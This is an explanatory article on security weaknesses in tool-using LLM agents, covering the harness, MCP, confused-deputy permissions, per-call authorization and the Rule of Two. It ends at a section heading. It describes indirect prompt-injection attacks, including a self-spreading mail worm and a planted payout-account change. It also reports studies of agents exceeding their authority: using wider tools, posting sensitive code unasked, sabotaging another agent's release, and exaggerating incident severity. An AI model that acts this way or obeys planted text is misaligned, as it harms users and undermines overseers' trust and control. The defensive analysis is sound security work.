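# Architectural security weaknesses in LLM agents with tools and network access, and how they are reported to developers

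## What an LLM agent is made of and where its weaknesses lie

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or delete a file on its own. In an LLM agent, software called the harness runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions the model proposes. People use agents to write and test code, search the web, answer customers and manage mail. The harness holds the tools, the access tokens for the user's accounts and the rules on when to ask for approval. In many products it also includes a sandbox, a restricted environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine.

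The harness affects how much harm a mistake can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A good part of an agent's security therefore depends on what the harness connects the model to, with whose permissions, and after which checks. An architectural weakness is a weakness in those connections. It remains even when each part works as programmed, which makes it hard to find by reading any one part's code and, as later cases show, hard to report.

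### One task, step by step

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built an early assistant that could read and send its user's email, which they used for security tests. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had tools for email, the address book, web search and a simple store of notes. An opening prompt described the tools and told the model to check whether a request needed any of them. Today's products are more elaborate but follow much the same cycle.

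Suppose the user types: "Did anyone move a meeting today? If so, let Dana know." The harness puts together one long text from the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. This text must fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. The model processes it and produces something like this:

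```json
{ "name": "read_email",
  "arguments": { "folder": "inbox", "since": "today" } }
```

That is a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. It has no effect until the harness carries it out. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, may ask the user for approval, and then contacts the mail service with the user's access token. The service returns six messages, which the harness adds to the context before running the model again. This time the output is a call to a sending tool, with Dana's address and a sentence about the meeting. The harness sends the message, adds the confirmation to the context and runs the model a third time. The model writes an ordinary answer for the user, and the loop ends because the answer contains no tool call.

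Every effect on the outside world passed through the harness, so ordinary code could refuse any call. But the harness received only the call, with no reliable record of whether the user's sentence, the developer's instructions or one of the six emails had led to it, and most of the security problems stem from that missing record.

### How the tools attach

Tools often come from a different developer than the harness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Agentic AI Foundation), is a common standard for attaching them. The MCP specification calls the application that the user runs the "host" and the programs that offer it tools and data "servers". In the MCP architecture, the host creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server, which may be a process on the user's machine or a remote service. According to MCP's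 *Tools* (2026), the client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a formal schema of the arguments for each. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the server returns the result to the model through the client.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate tool inputs and implement access controls. It only strongly recommends that a human be able to deny a tool call, so one compliant product can ask the user before sending each email while another never asks. Such choices affect a lot of software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release post gives close to half a billion. Automated builds inflate download counts, so these figures are a better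 guide to how much software depends on MCP than to how many people use it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

After the first tool call, the assistant's context holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and six emails written by people other than the user. The software combines all of this text into a single sequence, and the model has no built-in, verifiable way to tell where a passage came from or how much authority it carries. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

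Harnesses mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority. This helps, but the markers are part of the same text, and the priority is a learned tendency, so attackers can search for wordings that defeat it. Databases had a similar problem. Programs used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so visitors could insert commands of their own. Developers fixed this by sending values through a separate channel, whose contents the database never interprets as commands. Language models in general use have no channel with that guarantee.

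An attacker can therefore steer an agent without talking to it, by placing text in content that the agent will read and the model will follow as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this technique in 2023, when most work on prompt injection still assumed that the attacker was the user. The delivery methods they described included putting the text on a web page for a search to retrieve, emailing it to the victim, and placing it in the comments of a code package that a programmer later opens. The planted text can be as short as an instruction to fetch a longer text from elsewhere.

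The researchers tested several of these routes. In the mail assistant, an incoming message made the model read the user's address book and forward the message, which other people's assistants could then spread further, like a computer worm. In another test, the model copied part of the attack into its stored notes. After the researchers reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, which reactivated the attack. The researchers also targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, by hiding instructions in the invisible comments of a web page open in the browser. The assistant then coaxed a test user playing a journalist into giving a name and urged him to follow a link that could send the name to the attacker.

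In the Bing test, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, a text meant to make a model break its safety rules, but not when such a text came in through a web page. This difference has more to do with the product than with the model, because Microsoft had filtered what users typed but not the web pages Bing Chat read.

These results are qualitative demonstrations on models that are now more than three years old, and the mail tools in the tests returned prepared content and could not touch real accounts. Against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, the injections were much less effective inside a larger program. The underlying cause remains, however. In a March 2026 blog post on the labels that servers attach to their tools, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) still started from the premise that models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions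 from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

In the email assistant example, a stranger could send a seventh email with a sentence asking for the latest invoices to be sent to an outside address. The harness fetches this email along with the other six. If the attack works, the model produces a well-formed call to the sending tool, and the harness executes it because the user gave the assistant permission to send mail. The stranger doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a programming mistake.

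### The confused deputy and two older rules

Security engineers had a name for this pattern long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into programs a machine could run, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The staff also gave the compiler permission to write in its home directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned the file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

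Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a particular write. The obvious patches are inadequate because forbidding the billing file's name protects only one of several sensitive files, while forbidding the whole directory blocks people who have every right to write there. The code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong, without being changed, when someone gave the compiler another permission.

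A confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them leads to use on that person's behalf. Xu and colleagues apply the idea directly to agents. The mail assistant fits it well because the assistant is allowed to send mail from the user's account, the stranger is not, and the stranger's text leads the assistant to send it. The agent is a harder case in one respect, because Tymshare's user controlled only a file name in a fixed place, while any sentence in any email may influence which tool the model selects and what goes into every argument.

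Two design rules from 1975 are relevant to both stories. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* surveys how computers of the time kept users' information separate. Its first section, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight principles for doing this well.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent also needs the passenger lists for certain flights, which the airline has reason to keep from the reservation agent. Similarly, an assistant that only summarises mail should hold a token that lets it read mail but not send it. The stranger's email may still spoil the summary, but it cannot make the assistant send mail.

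Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A shopping tool built on the July 2026 version of MCP is a current example. That version has no sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping cart gives out an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument with each later call. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the identifier is not evidence that the agent presenting it may use the cart, and the server has to compare the cart's owner with the caller every time. The foundation says that a server that uses its own credentials to act for many callers is in "the classic confused-deputy position".

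These two rules are not enough on their own. At Tymshare, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write in that directory, but it needed to check whether the user could. Permission to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing file, though Hardy points out that the statistics file needs protection too. The mail assistant has the same problem. If its job is to answer mail, it needs to read and send, and a check that only confirms a valid token will let the stranger's request through. Per-call authorization adds the missing check of whether this call, to this recipient, is part of the current task.

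### A misled model, a coding error and an architectural weakness

Reports about agents often rest on the same kind of evidence, such as a recording of an assistant forwarding mail it should have left alone. Quite different faults could explain this evidence, and it matters which one is present because different people can repair them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system. That scope is sensible for a survey, but a developer deciding what to change needs finer distinctions.

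The model in an LLM agent can be misled by text it reads. For example, an assistant with no sending tool reads an email containing planted text and wrongly tells its user that Tuesday's meeting is off. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce similarly wrong summaries. The fault is in how the model responds to text, and the model's developer can work on it, mainly through training. Training makes such errors rarer but doesn't guarantee that they stop, and Xu and colleagues report that security analysts advise designing systems to withstand the confusion that remains. Developers dispute whether a misled model is by itself a vulnerability.

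A coding error is a more familiar kind of weakness. For example, the server behind the mail tool might save attachments under whatever file name the sender chose, without checking that the resulting path stays inside the attachments folder. A sender who picks the right name could then overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine. The server's maintainer can fix this in a few lines of code and release a new version. The error doesn't involve the model, so the server would need the same fix if a person were using the mail tool instead.

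The assistant that forwards invoices to a stranger has an architectural weakness. It can read mail from anyone and send mail to anyone, and nothing checks whether a message it receives should cause it to send one. The server delivered the messages accurately and the harness executed a valid call. A more resistant model would make the attack succeed less often, but an attacker could still succeed with wording that gets past the model. Whoever decides how the parts connect is responsible for the fix. Usually that is the harness's developer, who could restrict recipients or require the user's approval for any message to a new address. In a company, it may be the administrator who chose the permissions.

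With MCP, the user may well be the one who combined the tools. The project's maintainers observe that the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has, and that people routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. The mail server's developer cannot know what else a given user has installed, and can truthfully answer a report by saying that the server works as documented. The developers of the other servers in the session can give the same answer.

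Actual reports tend to combine these faults. The invoice attack requires both a misled model and an open path, and a coding error in a server could make the damage worse. To classify a report, it helps to ask what change, if any, would end the problem even if the model kept making mistakes. If that change belongs in one component's code, the report describes a coding error. If it belongs in permissions, connections or checks between components, the weakness is architectural.

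### The vocabulary of a report

The finder is the person or team that discovers a weakness, and the developer, or vendor, makes the affected product and can change it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The public notice, called an advisory, normally states the affected versions, the possible harm, and the version or setting that removes the weakness. Many advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for one vulnerability that scanners and update tools use to find affected software. Advisories often also rate severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 9 and above rated critical. The base score is calculated from fixed questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything.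 A high base score means that an attack would be easy or harmful, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try one. This process works most smoothly for a coding error in a single product that a new version can fix. When the weakness comes from a user combining a mail server with another tool, each sound on its own, there may be no faulty version for an advisory to list or a scanner to find.

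## Permissions wider than the task

A company that wants an assistant to summarise mail will often use a mail tool that someone else wrote. If that tool can also send mail, the assistant can too, even though nobody at the company chose to allow it. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, describes this problem in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. "Excessive agency" is its name for whatever lets a bad model output cause a damaging action. The bad output can have any cause, including a hallucination or an attack. OWASP traces the problem to excess functionality, excess permissions or excess autonomy, and one product can easily have all three.

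Excess functionality means that a tool can do things the job doesn't require. In one OWASP example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party tool that can also change and delete them. The term also covers a tool that the developer tried out and forgot to remove, and a tool that is meant to run one shell command but can run any command.

A tool has excess permissions when the account it uses allows more than the task requires. For example, a tool that only reads from a database might log in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. A system has excess autonomy when it takes high-impact actions without an independent check, for example if it deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

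For the mail assistant, OWASP suggests a read-only tool, a read-only token, a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft, or some combination. The read-only token is the strongest of these because the mail service itself enforces it. If the tool is read-only but the token still allows sending, any other code in the harness that can use the token can send mail. Requiring the user to press "send" protects them only if they read the drafts.

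### What agents do with the surplus

Excess permissions can matter even without an attacker, because some models use powers they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three with wider powers, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers also made calls to the narrow tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Six of the models used a wider tool in more than 30% of cases before trying all three narrow ones. The lowest rates, including those of Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, were below 10%.

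GPT-5.2 went straight to a wider tool in only 5 cases, but it turned to one in 35 cases after two narrow tools had failed. The benchmark is strict here, since a human might also try another route after two dropped connections. Still, an operator who leaves a broad tool available as a fallback should expect the agent to use it when narrower tools fail.

*OverAct* (2026) studies the same behavior with a focus on private data. Over 720 episodes, the benchmark compares the tools an agent calls with the minimum needed to fulfill the user's literal request. Giving the agent an exact list of permitted tools cut surplus calls substantially without lowering task completion. This result is a best case, because somebody has to know the right list beforehand.

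An agent can also use the right tool for something the user never asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers deliberately left such actions possible to see whether agents would refrain by themselves. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Raising the reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so filtering out attacks would leave much of the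 problem in place.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for those that did not. This is a correlation, and asking may be more common on easier tasks or among more careful models. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the model to judge when to ask. All ten models tested stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged the same action on paper. For one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models also took a test with explicit written rules and followed them almost perfectly, so models seem to have more trouble with unstated limits than with obeying stated ones.

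The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that the system's designers or operators, rather than the model, decide which actions need human approval.

### One account for everyone

Inside a company, an agent often serves many people but signs in to internal systems with a single service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. This is easy to set up, but the account needs enough access for the most demanding task of the most senior user. This gives everyone else who can talk to the agent a way to use that access. OWASP gives the example of a tool that is meant to read only the current user's documents but connects with an account that can open everyone's. Like Tymshare's operating system, the document system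 checks the program's permission but not that of the person asking.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn Hardy's confused deputy into a formal condition. They represent permissions as a graph whose points include users, tools, files, databases and the agent itself. R is the set of arrows between these points, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first may access or influence the second. Suppose an authenticated user starts a task and the agent then accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy if

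(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words, the user has no permission to reach the target, the agent does, and the agent goes ahead.

In one example, an employee signs in and types "show me all employee salaries". She doesn't have access to the human resources database, so a query under her own name would fail. The agent does have access, because it needs the database for administrative work. It sends the query under its own account, and the database returns the records, which the agent displays to her. No one planted any text, and the model did just what the user asked. The same request from the head of human resources would be proper, because that person also has access to the database, so the wording of a request can't show whether the agent should fulfil it.

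Siu and colleagues class this as a failure of "source authorization", the property that instructions come from authorized sources. But their formula for that property checks only whether the source is authenticated. The employee is authenticated, so a developer who implemented only this check would let the salaries through. The query fails their combined definition because of a separate condition on data flow, which requires an arrow from the origin of a tool's argument to its destination.

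The fix is to have the agent act with the user's permissions, which OWASP recommends enforcing in the downstream system. The user signs in through OAuth, a standard way of granting software limited access to an account, and the tool connects as that user with the narrowest scope the task needs. The human resources database then rejects the employee's query itself, however the model interprets it.

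This doesn't cover the mail assistant from the previous section. The user has permission to send mail from the account, so the formal condition isn't met, even though a stranger's email caused the assistant to send the message. Siu and colleagues classify that case as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an unauthenticated source causing an action that doesn't serve the user's task. Hardy's older sense of "confused deputy" covers both cases, and much of the literature on agents uses the term that way.

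A shared account also makes logs less useful as evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its account has permission to, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

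### Which tool, and which values

Even when a refund agent's accounts are set up correctly and it has only the tools it needs, the model still fills in the amount and recipient of each refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that are easy to confuse. Capability gating determines which tools the agent can call, while per-call authorization determines whether a call with given values may proceed at that moment. Checking the format of the arguments cannot replace per-call authorization, because an attacker's account number can be correctly formatted.

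Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited three sets of software that developers use to build agents. LangChain, audited together with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit used public source code and specified the exact version of each package (for LlamaIndex, release 0.14.23) so that others can read the same lines. It examined only whether anything checks the actual argument values in the model's tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call by default.

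LangChain extracts a tool name and input from the model's output, looks up the name in a table and runs the matching tool. It usually checks that the input has the right form. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but these can't be relied on to block it. They can also add a human approval step, but there is none by default. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but raises no security alert.

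Stripe's toolkit lets developers list the permitted actions and use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values the model chooses. Stripe's own remote servers may check more, but their code isn't public and the audit didn't cover them.

By default, all three products gate capabilities, but none authorizes individual calls. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim a CVE for this and presents the findings as candidates for hardening. The code behaves as documented, and the gap becomes a weakness only when an integrator (the developer who builds an application on the framework) connects a tool with real effects and adds no check. Not claiming a CVE seems right, because the vulnerability is in an application that the framework's maker has never seen.

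### A changed payout account

The paper's demonstration concerns a merchant whose agent can change the account that receives the merchant's income. Suppose the agent reads a message that presents new bank details as a routine finance update, and the model produces this call:

```json
{ "name": "update_payout_account",
  "arguments": { "account": "acct_ATTACKER_999" } }
```

LangChain's default dispatch runs the tool because the tool exists and the account is a well-formed string, so the payouts now go to the attacker. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this on the real framework with a simulated merchant system. The demonstration used a fixed output in place of a model's, which makes the result repeatable. It shows what the framework does with a bad call, but not how often a model would produce one.

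ScopeGate, the control that the paper proposes, is ordinary code between the model and the tools. It compares each call with a policy that the operator has written:

1. Scope: is this tool in the policy at all? Here it is, so the call moves on.
2. Authorization: is each restricted value on its list of approved values? The only approved account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
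3. Money ceiling: for payments and refunds, is the amount a finite number between zero and the limit?
4. Idempotency: does the request carry a trusted key that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice?
5. Default deny: only a call that has passed every check goes ahead, and any error inside ScopeGate counts as a refusal.

The attacker's call fails the second check. A change to the merchant's own approved account would pass that check and skip the money check, since no amount is involved, but it would need a valid key if the policy requires one.

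ScopeGate's money check now accepts only a finite number within range. An early version let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because NaN never counts as greater than the spending limit. The author's test suite found the error.

All of this works only if the model cannot change the policy. If the agent could add an account to the approved list, an attacker could plant a message telling it to do that first. Mellafe Zuvic also rules out policies that a model helped to write beforehand.

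To show that models do produce such calls, the paper uses a separate test of 27 models by the same author. In that test, the planted text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, the kind a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Both groups had high outliers, and the comparison has no confidence interval. The author inferred from price which models companies run.

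ScopeGate blocked all 48 bypass attempts in a prepared suite, which included look-alike characters, misspelled tool names and malformed amounts. In a further run of 40 rounds, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. None of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

These results come from one author testing their own attacks with simulated payments, and the model rates count attempts rather than breaches. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show how often such a gate would block real work. ScopeGate can't check whether a call fits the current task, so a refund below the ceiling to an approved customer will pass even if a planted sentence caused it. Fixed lists suit payout accounts, which rarely change, but a mail assistant writes to new people all the time, so its list would either block legitimate messages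 or grow until it excluded hardly anyone.

### Whose job is it to check?

Framework makers answer this criticism in their documentation. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to limit permissions to what the application needs, and to assume that a model will use its credentials in any way they allow. For example, if a database login can delete data, the developer should expect the model to delete data. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes security as a shared responsibility, with application developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools. By default, the framework's agents run every tool without asking the user, and Microsoft advises developers to require approval for actions that have side effects, involve sensitive data or are hard to undo.

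This division of labour seems reasonable because LangChain cannot know which bank account a merchant owns or how large a normal refund is. Only the integrator knows, so only the integrator can write the rule. The makers also limit what they treat as their own fault. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* page, for example, excludes issues that affect only its users and involve no vulnerability under LangChain's control.

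The advice about credentials doesn't help in the payout case, though. A tool for changing payout accounts needs a credential that can change them, and narrowing it further would break the tool. The tool also needs a check on the value it is given. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks for this in its guidance to agent developers. It says a written policy should authorize every tool call before execution, with the original user's identity passed along.

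So the makers have a strong case about who should write the rule, but a weaker one about what should happen when nobody has. A framework could refuse to run a tool with side effects until the integrator supplies a rule, even one that says "allow everything". Many developers would write exactly that, but the gap would then be an explicit choice that a reviewer could find, rather than the default when a developer does nothing.

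### Agents that nobody switched off

Permissions can also become too wide without being changed, when the task ends but the access remains. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, but these agents still had their credentials and connections. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, says this happens because in most companies nobody owns the agent, so nobody removes its access.

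An unsigned webhook from outside the organisation could still start roughly a quarter of the dormant agents. A webhook is a web address that triggers an action when it receives a message. Without a signature, the agent can't verify who sent the message, and in some cases anyone who knew the address could start the agent. 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's own configuration.

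The sample, as the press reported it, covers only the vendor's own customers, who may not resemble other companies. The 60-day figure also includes agents that run once a quarter as intended, so the 180-day figure is safer to quote. Even so, the pattern fits the Australian Signals Directorate's warning that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations keep them static, share them between agents or protect them poorly. Nobody is likely to notice the theft of a dormant agent's keys through a change in its work, because it isn't doing any. An expiry date on every credential would remove the access even if everyone forgot about the agent.

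### Permitted, but someone else's job

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should have only the permissions its current task needs. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, doubts that organisations can do this at scale. Companies grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but the work they assign changes by the hour. An on-call engineer may have permission to restart any team's service, but colleagues would still call it an unauthorized change if the engineer restarted one without being asked. Kanchi defines a violation of delegated scope as an action that changes something and that the system permits, but that falls outside what the agent's instructions assign to it.

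In the experiments, two agents running the same model worked in a simulated software-release system. Each agent had its own release to finish before a shared deadline, but its role also allowed it to cancel or restart the other's. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether the prompt listed interfering with the other agent's release as an option, and whether it stated what the agent would gain by interfering. Each of three models ran 52 episodes in every combination of these conditions.

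No model took the action in any episode where the prompt didn't list it, although the tool was always available. When competition, the listing and the stated gain were combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. The permission remains when the option is hidden, so hiding it is not a security measure. In a system that reads outside content, a planted text could mention the option. Kanchi left such attacks out of the study.

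Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of their 100 episodes, which were spread over smaller tests. This is encouraging, but Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested. The models' stated reasons also mostly concerned harm and fairness to the other agent, and far fewer mentioned whose job it was. A model that refrains for those reasons might still overstep where it sees no harm.

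Kanchi then added per-call authorization, using a monitor that refuses any action on a resource assigned to someone else, and tested it on a queue of security incidents in which both agents had enough time to meet their deadlines. Without the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. With it, both figures were zero. The monitor blocks interference by design, but the other agent could still have been late for another reason, so the absence of missed deadlines is a real result. A second model acting as a judge did nearly as well, with one missed deadline.

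That one missed deadline involved no interference as Kanchi defines it. The queue served the most severe incidents first, so an agent could delay the other incident by exaggerating the severity of its own. Setting that severity was part of the agent's assigned work, so the judge allowed the call, and the monitor would have allowed it too. Kanchi suggests verifying what agents report about their own work, which requires a source for the true severity that the agent can't influence. The study is a small simulation by one author, with an unusually tidy record of who owned what. Real assignments are vaguer and change during the day, so a monitor that relies on a record of them could be less accurate.

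## Chains of tools that are safe one at a time

Suppose a software project uses an agent to answer bug reports. One rule lets it run commands that only read files, because reading changes nothing. Another lets it post its findings in the project's public discussion, because that is where the answers belong. A stranger then files a report asking the agent to include the contents of a settings file. The agent reads the file and publicly posts its contents, including a password.

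Both calls, reading the file and posting, would pass per-call authorization. Whoever wrote the reading rule expected file contents to stay with the agent, and whoever wrote the posting rule expected the agent to have nothing secret to post. Each expectation was reasonable until the agent had both permissions. A gate such as ScopeGate could forbid reading that file, but it checks each post without taking into account what the agent has read, so it can't distinguish an ordinary answer from a leak.

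### Approvals that do not add up

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the term "compositional authorization failure" for cases where every action passes its own check but the actions together break a policy that covers the whole task. A guard that keeps a record of what happened earlier in the run can detect some of these failures, but others can't be detected from any single run, even with a complete record.

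The researchers tested the visible kind with a calendar agent that had consent to disclose only a limited amount. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but too many together exceeded the limit. With no guard, an agent running the model Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60, which is not a statistically significant improvement. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the model also affects whether the gap causes harm.

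Some leaks are invisible in any single run. A scheduling assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are free slots, so neither is wrong. But the calendar's free and busy times are the same in both runs, so only the confidential reason can explain the different offers.

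Pandey and colleagues write the policy as a condition on any two runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

low is the task and other non-sensitive input, and hi is the sensitive context, in this case the full calendar. D picks out the part of that context the agent may use, which is whether each slot is free. obs is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offered. In words, if two runs have the same task and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same thing in both.

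A single run can't break this condition because every run is consistent with itself. A guard that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs in the scheduling example. Using a more capable model as the guard doesn't help. The researchers asked nine language models to judge the runs step by step, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in 3 trials, compared with 1 for a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 trials.

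A developer who wants to detect such leaks has to accept false alarms or compare runs, either in operation or in a later audit. The developer can also prevent them by ensuring that the step that writes the offer receives only the free and busy times, so the reason can't affect the offer. This takes an extra run and loses any benefit the hidden information would have had.

The proof is convincing, but how often agents leak in this way is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in any of 80 scheduling trials. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers assessed six published guards from their designs without running them. They judged that asking a human to approve each tool call would catch none of eight classes of failure, while the strongest designs would catch all but the leak between runs. The password example is one of the easier cases because the read and the post occur in the same run,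 so a guard that tracked the file's contents could stop the post.

### The lethal trifecta

A developer can also look for dangerous chains before the agent runs by checking which kinds of tools it has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker plants text in the untrusted content to make the agent fetch the private data and send it out.

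The test's main advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to predict how an attacker will word the text. A list of tools is much easier to check than every sentence an agent might read. Willison distrusts products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this problem since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route data took out. These fixes don't protect people who combine tools themselves through MCP. Even one tool can provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read both public issues, which anyone can write, and private code repositories. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which an attacker could use to send private data out.

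### The Rule of Two

Meta's security staff built on this idea a few months later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

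An agent that needs all three shouldn't work autonomously. It needs a person's approval, another reliable check, or a new session with an empty context window.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which is much like the mail assistant that forwards invoices to a stranger. There are three ways to restrict it. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It could run without real private data, for example in a test environment, which removes [B] but doesn't help much if someone needs to manage a real inbox. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft, which limits [C]. The last option is probably best for most people, because the assistant can still read all their mail and prepare replies.

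The rule also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by browsing the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because any planted text from the web is still in the context. Cutting off communication is not enough if the agent can change records in the internal system, since the planted text could contain instructions to do that instead.

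The Rule of Two differs most from the trifecta in [C], which also covers changes to state. If a planted email tells an agent to delete the user's documents, no data leaves, so the trifecta doesn't describe the attack. The Rule of Two covers it because deletion changes state. The same is true of the changed payout account, where the attacker wanted the merchant's income rather than the merchant's data. The Rule of Two is therefore the better check for any agent that can delete, pay or reconfigure something.

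The rule still has a gap when an agent reads untrusted text and changes state but has no sensitive access. Meta's original diagram marked this combination as safe. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected in *New prompt injection papers* that the combination can still cause harm, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public help page could fill the page with false advice without accessing private data. The rule's developers accepted the objection, changed the diagram, and described the rule as a minimum bar.

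Neither test covers harm that starts without text from an attacker. The employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries was a signed-in user, and Kanchi's agents interfered with each other's releases although nobody had planted any text. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. So an agent can pass both tests and still have far more access than its job requires.

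### Counting the combinations

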